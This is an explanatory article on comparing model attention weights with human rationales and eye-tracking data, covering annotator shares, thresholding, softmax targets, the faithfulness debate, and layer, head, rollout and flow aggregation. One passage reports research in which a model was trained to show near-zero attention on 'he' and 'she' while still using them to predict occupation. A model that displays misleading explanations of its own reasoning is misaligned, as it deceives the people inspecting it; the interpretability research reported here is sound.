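# Comparing Graded Human Attention with Model Attention, and What Thresholding Does to the Comparison

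## What is compared when model attention is set against human attention?

Attention is a mechanism in many neural networks that gives each part of an input a numerical weight and combines the parts in proportion to those weights. The parts are words or fragments of words in a text, and regions in a picture. People also attend unevenly. Readers look longer at some words than at others, and people who have to justify a judgement can usually point to the phrases behind it. To compare the two, researchers record a model's weights, collect highlights or eye movements from people on the same input, and turn each into a list of numbers over the same words. They then calculate how well the lists agree.

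### Attention weights

Take a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers that encodes the word and often some of its context) and must then condense all these vectors into one. A plain average would count "the" as heavily as "superb". Attention uses a weighted average instead. In the version that Jain and Wallace (2019) examine in *Attention is not Explanation*, the network calculates a score $s_t$ for the vector $h_t$ at each position $t$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

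$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the attention weight $\alpha_t$ is the share of attention that goes to position $t$. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the scores along with all the network's other parameters. The only target is normally the correct label, with no information about which words should receive weight.

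In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each word's new vector is a weighted average of the transformed vectors of the words around it. This averaging is repeated in every layer, and several times in parallel within each layer. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates it with the review "This movie is great. I love it." and BERT, a widely studied transformer. BERT places a special classification token before the text and predicts the label from that token's final vector. Among the ordinary words, "great" and "love" receive the highest weights from the classification token in the second-to-last layer. This makes it easy to read the weights as a list of reasons for the prediction.

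A transformer produces far more weights than there are words, so the weights have to be condensed. In the definition that *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) uses, the result is a vector with one importance score per token, which ranks the tokens. Such a vector is called an attention map.

### Rationales

Human attention is usually represented by a rationale, the words or regions that a person marks as the reason for a label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined seven text datasets with rationales into the *ERASER* benchmark, which covers tasks from film-review sentiment to fact checking. They point out that a rationale should be sufficient to support the label but need not include all the supporting evidence. An annotator who has found one damning phrase in a long review may leave the next three unmarked, so a missing mark is weaker evidence than a mark.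 For some of the datasets, they therefore also collected annotations in which people marked all the supporting evidence.

The marks also have to line up with the model's units, because people mark whole words and BERT splits rarer words into fragments. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) gives every fragment of a marked word the value 1 and all other fragments the value 0.

One annotator's highlights thus give a list of ones and zeros. Highlights from several annotators carry more information, because annotators rarely mark the same words. Suppose five people read the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and mark the words that bear on the reviewer's opinion. All five mark "superb", three mark "drags", and "plot" and "acting" get one mark each. The fraction of annotators who marked a word is its annotator share. The shares here add up to 2.0, so dividing each by 2.0 makes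 them sum to 1, as attention weights always do. The table shows them beside the attention of three models, A, B and C. The annotators and models are invented.

| Word | Marks (of 5) | Annotator share | Normalised share | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| plot | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| drags | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
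| but | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| acting | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| superb | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Model A's attention looks much like the annotators'. Its largest weight is on "superb" and its next largest is on "drags". It puts small, equal weights on "plot" and "acting", and a little weight on words that no annotator marked.

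Model B's attention weights are all close to 0.125, the weight each word would get if attention were spread evenly. Its two largest weights still fall on "drags" and "superb", the two words that most annotators marked, but in the reverse order.

Model C puts half its attention on "superb", exactly matching the annotators' normalised share, and almost none on the words no annotator marked. Oddly, it gives slightly more weight to "plot", which only one annotator marked, than to "drags".

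### Graded maps and binary masks

The human columns in the table are graded, so they distinguish a word that everyone marked from one that three people marked. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a list of graded values like this a soft rationale, and contrast it with a hard rationale, in which each word is either selected (1) or not (0). They convert soft rationales to hard ones with a threshold of 0.5. Applied to the annotator shares above, this threshold selects "drags" and "superb" and gives the binary mask 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The mask omits the single votes for "plot" and "acting" and no longer distinguishes between the two selected words.

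Model attention weights are also graded, and a cutoff can turn them into a mask. Mihaila applies one to the methods he compares, keeping the 3 highest-scoring tokens per text on one dataset and the 9 highest on another, because the human rationales he compares them with are binary. DeYoung and colleagues use one set of measures for models that select words and another for models that score them. In their benchmark, the second set compares graded model scores with binary human marks. Studies with "attention" in their titles may therefore use graded values for both humans and models, for models only, or for neither.

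### Plausibility and faithfulness

Even if a measure confirms that model A's map agrees closely with the annotators', as it appears to, that agreement does not establish that A called the review positive because of "superb". Inferring the cause from the agreement conflates plausibility with faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in work on rationales means how well it agrees with human reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output.

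Lyu and colleagues describe two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. If one instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, it would be as plausible as possible but contain no information about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. To illustrate the practical risk, they imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at the prediction.

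A mismatch is just as hard to interpret. Model C's extra weight on "plot" could mean that C relies on that word, perhaps because of a quirk in its training data. Alternatively, C may rely on "drags", as people do, while its attention weights fail to reflect this. Comparing the weights with the human map can't show which explanation is right.

Tests of faithfulness instead change the model's input and measure the effect on its output. Two such measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are calculated without human marks. The comprehensiveness score of DeYoung and colleagues is the fall in the model's confidence in its original answer when the rationale words are deleted, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.55 gives a score of 0.35. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the rationale words are kept, and here a smaller drop is better.

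Plausibility and faithfulness also diverge in real models, partly because a model can be trained for plausibility directly. Eilertsen and colleagues added a penalty to a hate-speech classifier for attention that departs from human rationales. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 100 increased a measure of overlap with those rationales from 0.019 to 0.572, according to *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025). Muscato and colleagues later retrained this model and a rival that also learns from human rationales. On English posts, the overlap was 0.539 for the first model and 0.141 for the rival, yet the rival scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.479 against 0.417). Sufficiency, another measure of faithfulness, favoured the first model. Such measures can disagree even about two explanations of a single output, ranking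 them in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes.

### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are mostly not faithful explanations of a model's predictions, and researchers have disputed the question since. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

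The first test compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by two other measures: how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and how far it moves when the word is deleted. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. In a recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence, attention agreed only modestly with the two measures on sentences from film reviews (τ of about 0.4 and 0.33), and hardly at all on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement was much closer, with a τ of 0.69 for the first measure on the film sentences. The contrast suggests that part of the cause is the mixing of information between words. In a recurrent network or a transformer, the vector at "superb" already carries information from neighbouring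 words, so the attention weight on that position applies to their information too.

In their second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network untouched. In one negative review, the model's attention was concentrated on "waste". They constructed another set of weights that favoured "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is firmly negative. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the output.

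The main reply came the same year from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the first test convincing but criticized the second. In a trained network, a component that learned together with the rest of the model computes the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had removed that component and picked new weights separately for each review. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, all feeding into a single number, so many weightings can be expected to reach the same answer, and finding another explanation doesn't show that the first is false.

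Wiegreffe and Pinter backed this up by training complete models to copy the original predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, though the differences in attention were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of classification quality, at most 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the contrived weights. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter, although on one set of medical records the contrived weights did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. The criticism doesn't undermine comparisons with human highlights, because they aim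 only at plausibility.

Lyu and colleagues describe how Pruthi and co-workers trained a model to give "he" and "she" almost no attention but still use them to guess a person's occupation. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. But those methods are an unreliable standard for judging attention. Neely and colleagues found that, on a transformer, they often disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with attention. This weakens Jain and Wallace's first test, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had not challenged.

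Changing attention directly and observing the output avoids the need for a separate standard of comparison, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) holds that inspecting weights alone cannot establish causes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) intervened on four models that generate text. They raised the attention weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent and tested whether the models made better use of the preceding text. Two models showed no effect, a third seemed to get slightly worse, and in the fourth gains and losses roughly cancelled. The evidence is modest because the models were small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances, while the null results concern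 longer ones. It is still consistent with Jain and Wallace's altered film review, where changing the weights also left the output largely unchanged.

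## Where do graded human values come from, and what do they mean?

Researchers make graded human maps mainly by counting how many people highlighted each word or by measuring how long people looked at it. In the example, "drags" has the value 0.6 because three of five annotators marked it. Eye-tracking could also give a word the value 0.6, but the number would then be a proportion of reading time.

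### From highlights to annotator shares

With $n$ annotators, the annotator share of word $i$ is the average of their marks:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ marked the word and 0 otherwise. The number of annotators limits how finely a share can grade words. Three annotators allow only four values (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), and five allow six. Mohseni and co-workers used ten annotators for their masks, which allows eleven values.

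Three annotators per post is common because of one widely used dataset, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. Some posts have highlights from only two people, so the share who highlighted a given word can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Annotators also sometimes highlighted posts they had not labelled, which meant justifying a label that others had chosen.

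Annotators of these posts often marked different words. Muscato and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 on the highlights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators per comment, agreement was 0.62.

A share based on so few annotators is also imprecise. If 60 per cent of all potential annotators would mark "drags", a panel of three would give it a share of 0 about 6 per cent of the time, 0.33 about 29 per cent of the time, 0.67 about 43 per cent and 1 about 22 per cent. Two words that people in general find equally relevant can therefore easily get shares of 0.33 and 0.67.

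### The HateXplain target

Mathew and colleagues wanted to train models to attend to the highlighted words, so they needed a human map that sums to 1, as attention weights do. They calculated the annotator shares and passed them through a softmax, the function that also produces attention weights. In its standard form with a temperature $\tau$, the softmax turns the shares into target values $g_i$ as follows:

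$$g_i = \frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{a_k/\tau}}$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ widens the gap between the values of marked and unmarked words, which Mathew and colleagues point out may otherwise be too close together. At $\tau = 1$, a word that everyone marked gets only $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of a word that no one marked. The average post has about 23 tokens, of which annotators highlighted between five and six. If all annotators marked the same five of 23 tokens, the other 18 would together receive 57 per cent of the target. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 cuts this to about 2 per cent.

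Applied to the film sentence, the formula gives these maps:

| Word | Annotator share | Share divided by sum | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 0.5 | Softmax, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| drags | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| plot, acting (each) | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The, but, the, is (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

All four maps derived from the shares rank the words in the same order, so a measure that uses only the order gives the same result for each. Dividing by the sum also preserves the ratio of 5 to 3 between "superb" and "drags", but under the softmax the ratio depends on the temperature, rising from about 1.5 at $\tau = 1$ to 7.4 at $\tau = 0.2$.

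This is enough to change which model looks more human, even when the annotators' highlights are the same. The absolute differences between a model's weights and the simple normalised shares sum to 0.20 for model A and 0.98 for model B, whose attention is almost even. Against the softmax map at $\tau = 1$, they sum to 0.57 for A and 0.21 for B.

Mathew and colleagues tuned the temperature on validation data and report that they selected their settings by the models' performance, but they don't give the chosen value. Tuning this way is reasonable for a training target. However, the sharpness of the map then reflects what helped a classifier, not anything the annotators expressed, which matters if the map is reused as a record of human attention.

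Nobody highlighted anything in the posts labelled normal, so Mathew and colleagues gave every token in them the same value, 1 divided by the length of the post. This applies to 7,814 of the 19,229 posts with a majority label, or 41 per cent. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) keeps this rule. It is a sensible default for training, since no word in a harmless post should stand out as hateful. But the values are not based on anything annotators marked, so a study of human attention should leave these posts out.

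Training on the target did not always bring attention closer to the highlights. Mathew and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises how well the attention weights rank marked words above unmarked ones. It rose from 0.643 to 0.841 in a recurrent network but fell from 0.778 to 0.626 in BERT, even though BERT's classification accuracy improved slightly.

Averaging is also only one way to combine annotators' marks. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) tried two others on the same dataset: a "conservative" target, which keeps a word only if all annotators marked it, and a "lenient" one, which keeps it if anyone did. In the film sentence, the conservative target would keep only "superb", while the lenient one would add "drags", "plot" and "acting". Both targets led to better scores for agreement with human rationales than the average did, though no improvement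 had been expected from the lenient one. If two such different rules can both beat the average, better scores after training are weak evidence that a target represents people's judgements more accurately.

### What a share of 0.6 means

A share gives the fraction of people in a group who marked a word, such as three out of five, but not how much the word mattered to any of them.

The share of annotators who mark a word is still arguably a rough measure of its importance. Suppose each annotator privately judges how much each word matters and marks every word above a personal cutoff. A word that matters more to people on average will then usually get a higher share. But very different opinions can produce the same share. A share of 0.6 for "drags" could mean that all five annotators find it mildly relevant but only three are willing to mark mildly relevant words, or that three find it decisive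 and two find it irrelevant.

Shares also have a ceiling. "Superb" has a share of 1.0, and so would a much weaker word if all five annotators marked it. At the low end, a single mark for "acting" might mean that the other four annotators thought the word irrelevant, or only that they stopped after marking "superb".

Asking each person for a graded judgement would separate some of these cases. The Gaze4Hate dataset (Alaçam, Hoeken and Zarrieß, 2024) does this for whole sentences. Its 43 participants read 90 positive, neutral and hateful German sentences about women. They rated each sentence from 1 (very positive) to 7 (extremely hateful), then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

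Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, used the confidence ratings to investigate why participants disagreed. For each rating, they calculated its distance from the mean of the other participants' ratings. They split the ratings by distance and by confidence, both relative to the participant's own average. Participants were relatively confident in 881 of the 1,451 ratings that were unusually far from everyone else's, or about three in five, and relatively unsure of the other 570.

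Word highlights presumably mix confident and hesitant judgements too, and a count of marks can't separate them. Graded ratings for individual words could show the difference, but they would take considerable effort. An annotator who now highlights five or six words in a 23-token post would have to make 23 judgements.

### Fixations and reading time

Eye-tracking produces a graded value for every word without requiring the reader to rate anything. When people read, their eyes jump along the line and rest between jumps. Each rest, called a fixation, typically lasts about a quarter of a second. The tracker records where each fixation falls on the screen, and software assigns it to a word.

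First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on a word. Total reading time is the sum of all fixations on it, including those from later returns, which reading researchers call regressions. Suppose someone reads the film sentence, skips the four short function words, and goes back to "drags" after reaching the end:

| Word | Fixations (ms) | First fixation duration (ms) | Total reading time (ms) | Share of total |
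|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 180 | 180 | 180 | 0.18 |
| drags | 240, then 120 | 240 | 360 | 0.36 |
| acting | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.20 |
| superb | 260 | 260 | 260 | 0.26 |

"Superb" ranks highest by first fixation duration, but "drags" ranks highest by total reading time. The reader may have returned to "drags" to weigh the complaint against the praise, or because the turn at "but" was confusing, and the recording would look the same either way.

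To compare reading times with attention weights, researchers normalise them. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, divide each participant's total reading time on a word by that participant's total for the whole text and then average over participants:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{T_{pi}}{\sum_k T_{pk}}$$

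$T_{pi}$ is the total reading time of participant $p$ on word $i$, and $P$ is the number of participants. Dividing before averaging keeps slow readers from counting more than fast ones. The values sum to 1, so they shrink as texts get longer. In a 97-word text, even reading would give each word about 0.01. A value of 0.6 would be extraordinary there, whereas an annotator share of 0.6 is not unusual in a text of any length.

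Highlights and gaze also differ in timing. People usually highlight after making a decision, which gives them a chance to construct a justification for it. Gaze records what they did while they were still working on the task, which Brandl and colleagues regard as one of its attractions. But reading time depends on much besides relevance. People generally spend longer on long words, rare words and words that are hard to fit into the sentence, so they can look longer at an unfamiliar surname than at the verb that settles the question.

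Brandl and colleagues found a related effect at the level of whole texts, where long reading times were often a sign of difficulty. The longer participants spent on a text, the more likely they were to answer the question about it wrongly, with correlations between reading time and accuracy ranging from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German. In Spanish and German, accuracy was also lower when reading time was spread more evenly over the words.

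### Webcam gaze against annotated answers

Laboratory eye-trackers are expensive and require people to come in person, so Brandl and colleagues asked whether recordings from ordinary webcams could replace annotated rationales as a standard for judging explanations of models. They used WebQAmGaze, a dataset in which participants looked for the answer to a question in a short text. The question was visible before, during and after reading.

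The annotated "rationale" was the answer itself, a span of a few words that crowdworkers marked and a majority vote selected. Brandl and colleagues tested whether people looked longer at these words by calculating the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer word has a higher reading value than a randomly chosen other word (0.5 is chance level).

| | English | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
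| Participants | 126 | 51 | 19 |
| Texts | 71 | 42 | 25 |
| Average tokens per text | 97 | 96 | 80 |
| Average tokens per answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Mean webcam accuracy in calibration | 30.6% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Mean AUROC of gaze for the answer | about 0.6 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |

People looked slightly longer at the answers. The German figure may be higher partly because the German answers are shorter. When Brandl and colleagues split the English data by answer length, gaze identified short answers about 10 percentage points better than long ones. The German sample is also very small.

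Poor recordings explain part of the weak result. On a subset of the English texts, 19 unpaid volunteers had better webcam accuracy than the paid crowdworkers, and the median AUROC for their gaze was between 0.77 and 0.81. Ten more people took part at the University of Copenhagen, all on the same laptop under the same lighting, but their webcam accuracy still ranged from 11 to 70 per cent. It averaged 20 per cent for people who wore glasses and 54 per cent for those who did not. However, removing recordings with accuracy below 20 per cent from the main dataset hardly raised the AUROC.

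The rest probably comes from the comparison itself. To recognise an answer, a reader has to read the words around it, and someone who finds it near the end has already spent time on everything before it. The AUROC in English did fall as the answer came later in the text. The answer span is a narrow standard because it leaves out the words that led the reader to the answer. It is also binary, giving every word inside it the same value, so it can't show that participants looked longer at one part of an answer than another, as they did in an example about the department that houses a costume collection's works on paper, where they spent more time on the first part of the answer than on the second.

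Brandl and colleagues then examined whether gaze and answers lead to the same verdict on explanation methods. They trained four multilingual transformers on question answering in each language, which gave twelve combinations of model and language, and compared five ways of scoring the words:

- average attention in the first layer
- average attention in the last layer
- attention rollout, which combines attention across layers
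- Gradient × Input, which multiplies the input by the output's sensitivity to it
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network until it reaches the words.

For each method, the procedure ranks the words by the model's scores and keeps running totals of those scores and of the human gaze values down the list. It compares the two totals using the area under a curve. If the scores and gaze values are concentrated on the same words, the human total rises quickly at the top of the list. The procedure uses the graded gaze values directly, so it needs no cutoff.

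The two gradient-based methods, Gradient × Input and LRP, generally ranked above the three attention-based ones when judged against the answers. In the separate test of how well each method picks out answer words, LRP had an AUROC between about 0.67 and 0.96, while the attention-based methods were mostly below 0.65. The ranking by gaze was less consistent, but it correlated significantly with the ranking by answers in nine of the twelve combinations. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

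Gaze identifies the answer words poorly but can still rank methods reasonably well, probably in part because random errors in individual recordings tend to cancel out over many texts. Averaging does not remove systematic differences, such as the tendency of first-layer attention to rank higher against gaze than against the annotated answers. Earlier studies had also found that attention in early layers correlates with reading time. First-layer attention is therefore more likely to appear human-like if a researcher uses gaze as the human standard instead of annotated answers.

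Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze cannot yet fully replace good rationales but is useful where collecting rationales is not feasible. The evidence supports using it to rank methods, at least for question answering in three European languages, but gives much less support for using it to identify which words people relied on.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) argues that webcam calibration is too unreliable to capture the small eye movements of reading. It uses mouse-tracking instead, where people uncover the text bit by bit with the cursor. Its dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 preference judgements with three annotators each, and records each annotator's reading process, choice and rationale. Because the reading data and the choice come from the same person, it avoids one weakness of the webcam study, which compared one group's gaze with answers marked by another.

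### Gaze and highlights from the same readers

Gaze4Hate also contains gaze and highlights from the same people, recorded with laboratory equipment, so it is well suited to testing whether readers look longest at the words they later mark. However, the 2025 analysis by Alaçam and colleagues relates gaze to ratings of whole sentences and does not use the highlights.

Its results still help interpret long looks. Of the gaze measures, the number of fixations best predicted whether a participant would rate a sentence as hateful, and more hateful sentences received more fixations. But as participants' confidence fell, they also made more frequent fixations and returned to earlier words more often. Extra looking could therefore reflect the hatefulness of a sentence or the reader's uncertainty about it. The analysis doesn't show whether the additional fixations fell on the hateful words.

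No gaze measure predicted how far a participant's rating would differ from everyone else's. Alaçam and colleagues did not find this surprising, since people reading a sentence have little idea how others will judge it. Intermediate annotator shares record disagreement between people, so on this evidence reading times are not a substitute for those shares.

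## How is a model's attention reduced to one score per word?

A human map of the film sentence has eight values, one per word. BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel sets of attention weights called heads. Each head has a square matrix with a row and a column for each token. The eight unsplit words, plus a classification token at the start and a separator at the end, make ten tokens. For this sentence, the model therefore produces 144 matrices of 100 weights each, or 14,400 weights, and there are several defensible ways to reduce them to eight values.

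### Layers and heads

The simplest procedure is to average attention across the heads of one layer. Researchers disagree about which layer to use. The 2025 review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* lists some studies that use early layers, others that use the final layer, and several that examine many layers.

The choice of layer changes the measured agreement with people. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) compared model attention with the reading times of 24 people who were choosing between chatbot answers. Agreement was highest in the first layer for encoders such as BERT, which process the whole text at once, and in the middle and upper layers for most of the decoders, which generate text from left to right. A study that used the first layer of every model would therefore tend to favour encoders.

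Lopez-Cardona and colleagues represented each model by its best layer. This treats different architectures more fairly, but choosing the layer on the same data used to calculate the result inflates it a little. Suppose all layers agreed with people equally well, and the measured correlations differed only by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 12 layers would then exceed the true value by about 0.03 on average, and the best of 32 by about 0.04. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*. Their participants read five articles. The researchers chose the layer using four of the articles and calculated the score on the fifth, repeating this for each article in turn.

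Averaging the heads is questionable too, because heads in one model can behave very differently. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates four patterns in the language model Gemma-3-4B. One head puts nearly all its weight on the first token, another has each token attend to itself, a third spreads its weight evenly, and a fourth attends to a few scattered tokens. An average would include all four heads, even though none of them would be a good guide to which words are important.

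Useful heads can be rare. *Gaze Heads* (2026) scored 1,152 heads in a model that describes pictures, based on how closely each head's attention followed the image region being described. (Despite the title, the scores don't involve human gaze.) Most heads scored 0.05 or less, but a small group, mainly in layers 20 to 28 of 36, had scores reaching above 0.5. Averaging over all heads would largely hide that group.

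Attention heads can relate to human gaze in opposite ways. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared models with people on abstract pattern problems. In every model tested, attention that favoured new elements followed the changes in human gaze from pattern to pattern, and attention that favoured repeated elements showed the opposite relationship. An average of the two kinds of head could show little relation to human gaze even though each kind is strongly related to it.

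### Rows and columns

Each row of an attention matrix shows how one token distributes its attention, and each column shows how much attention one token receives. For a classifier like BERT, the obvious choice is the row of the classification token, which the model uses to predict the label. The alternative, used by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, is to average all the rows. This gives the attention each word receives from the whole text, and it also works for models without a classification token.

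A small invented model shows how much the word scores depend on the choice. It has two layers with one head each, and its input is the classification token followed by "acting" and "superb".

| Attention from | Layer 1: to class. token | to acting | to superb | Layer 2: to class. token | to acting | to superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| class. token | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| acting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
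| superb | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In layer 2, the classification token gives "acting" three times as much attention as "superb" (0.6 against 0.2). But averaged over all three rows, "superb" receives nearly twice as much as "acting" (0.57 against 0.30).

### Attention rollout

The vectors that layer 2 attends to already mix information from several words. In layer 1, the position of "acting" gave 0.8 of its attention to "superb". Much of the information that the classification token gets from "acting" in layer 2 is therefore about "superb".

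Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both take account of the residual connection, which adds the output of each attention step to the vector that was already at that position. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by mixing the attention matrix $W$ of each layer in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token attends only to itself:

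$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout then multiplies the adjusted matrices. With two layers, the rollout is $A_2A_1$. Each entry is a sum over all routes from an output position to an input word, where each route contributes the product of its weights.

In the example, the classification token's row in layer 2 becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are the shares it takes from the three positions below. In layer 1, the adjusted weights from those positions to "superb" are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the rollout score of "superb" is

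$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.33$$

The same calculation gives 0.23 for "acting" and 0.44 for the classification token, and the three scores sum to 1. Rollout thus ranks "superb" above "acting", the reverse of their order in the classification token's last-layer row.

The equal mix of attention and the residual connection is a convention, and changing it can change the result. If the mix in each layer is 0.2 attention and 0.8 residual connection, "acting" scores 0.133 and "superb" 0.125, so "acting" again scores higher.

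### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same network as a system of pipes. Each adjusted weight is the capacity of a pipe between two positions in neighbouring layers. A word's score is the most that can flow between the output position and that word without exceeding any pipe's capacity, given that the flow into each intermediate position must equal the flow out of it.

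Three routes connect the classification token at the top with "superb" at the bottom, one through each middle position, and each can carry only as much as its narrower pipe:

$$\min(0.6,\,0.2) + \min(0.3,\,0.4) + \min(0.1,\,0.9) = 0.6$$

"Acting" gets 0.45 and the classification token 0.7. The scores don't sum to 1 because the method calculates the maximum flow for each word separately, as if the whole network were available to that word. In this example the routes share no pipes, so we can add their capacities. Routes in deeper networks share pipes, so finding the maximum requires a dedicated algorithm.

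The next table removes the classification token and rescales the two words to sum to 1.

| Method | acting | superb |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, classification token's row | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average of all rows | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Rollout, attention share 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Rollout, attention share 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Flow takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

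### Does tracing attention back improve agreement?

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods by comparing the scores with how much each word affected the model's output. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with the output's sensitivity to each word instead, and the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, respectively.

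Studies disagree on whether combining attention across layers matches human data better than using the last layer alone. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, found that flow agreed with reading times much better than the last layer's average did. Picking the best last-layer head for each sentence generally didn't close the gap. Mihaila compared attention with highlighted words instead, and found that rollout did worse than raw last-layer attention on film reviews (token F1 of 0.133 and 0.327, respectively) and almost the same on hate speech (0.356 and 0.362).

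The studies use different human signals and different tracing methods, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Flow and rollout also spread attention in different ways, and Mihaila's comparison counts only the top few words. Still, the evidence gives no reason to assume that tracing attention back through the layers always makes it more like human attention.

### From word pieces to words

When a model's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, researchers have to combine the pieces' weights. Suppose it splits "superb" into "super" and "b", and model A from the first section gives them weights of 0.30 and 0.12. The model's weight on "drags" is 0.28. A researcher can add the two pieces, average them or keep the larger one:

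| Rule | superb | drags | superb, renormalised | drags, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The sum and the maximum rank "superb" first, while the mean ranks "drags" first. Only the sum keeps the weights' total at 1, so the weights need renormalising after taking the maximum or the mean.

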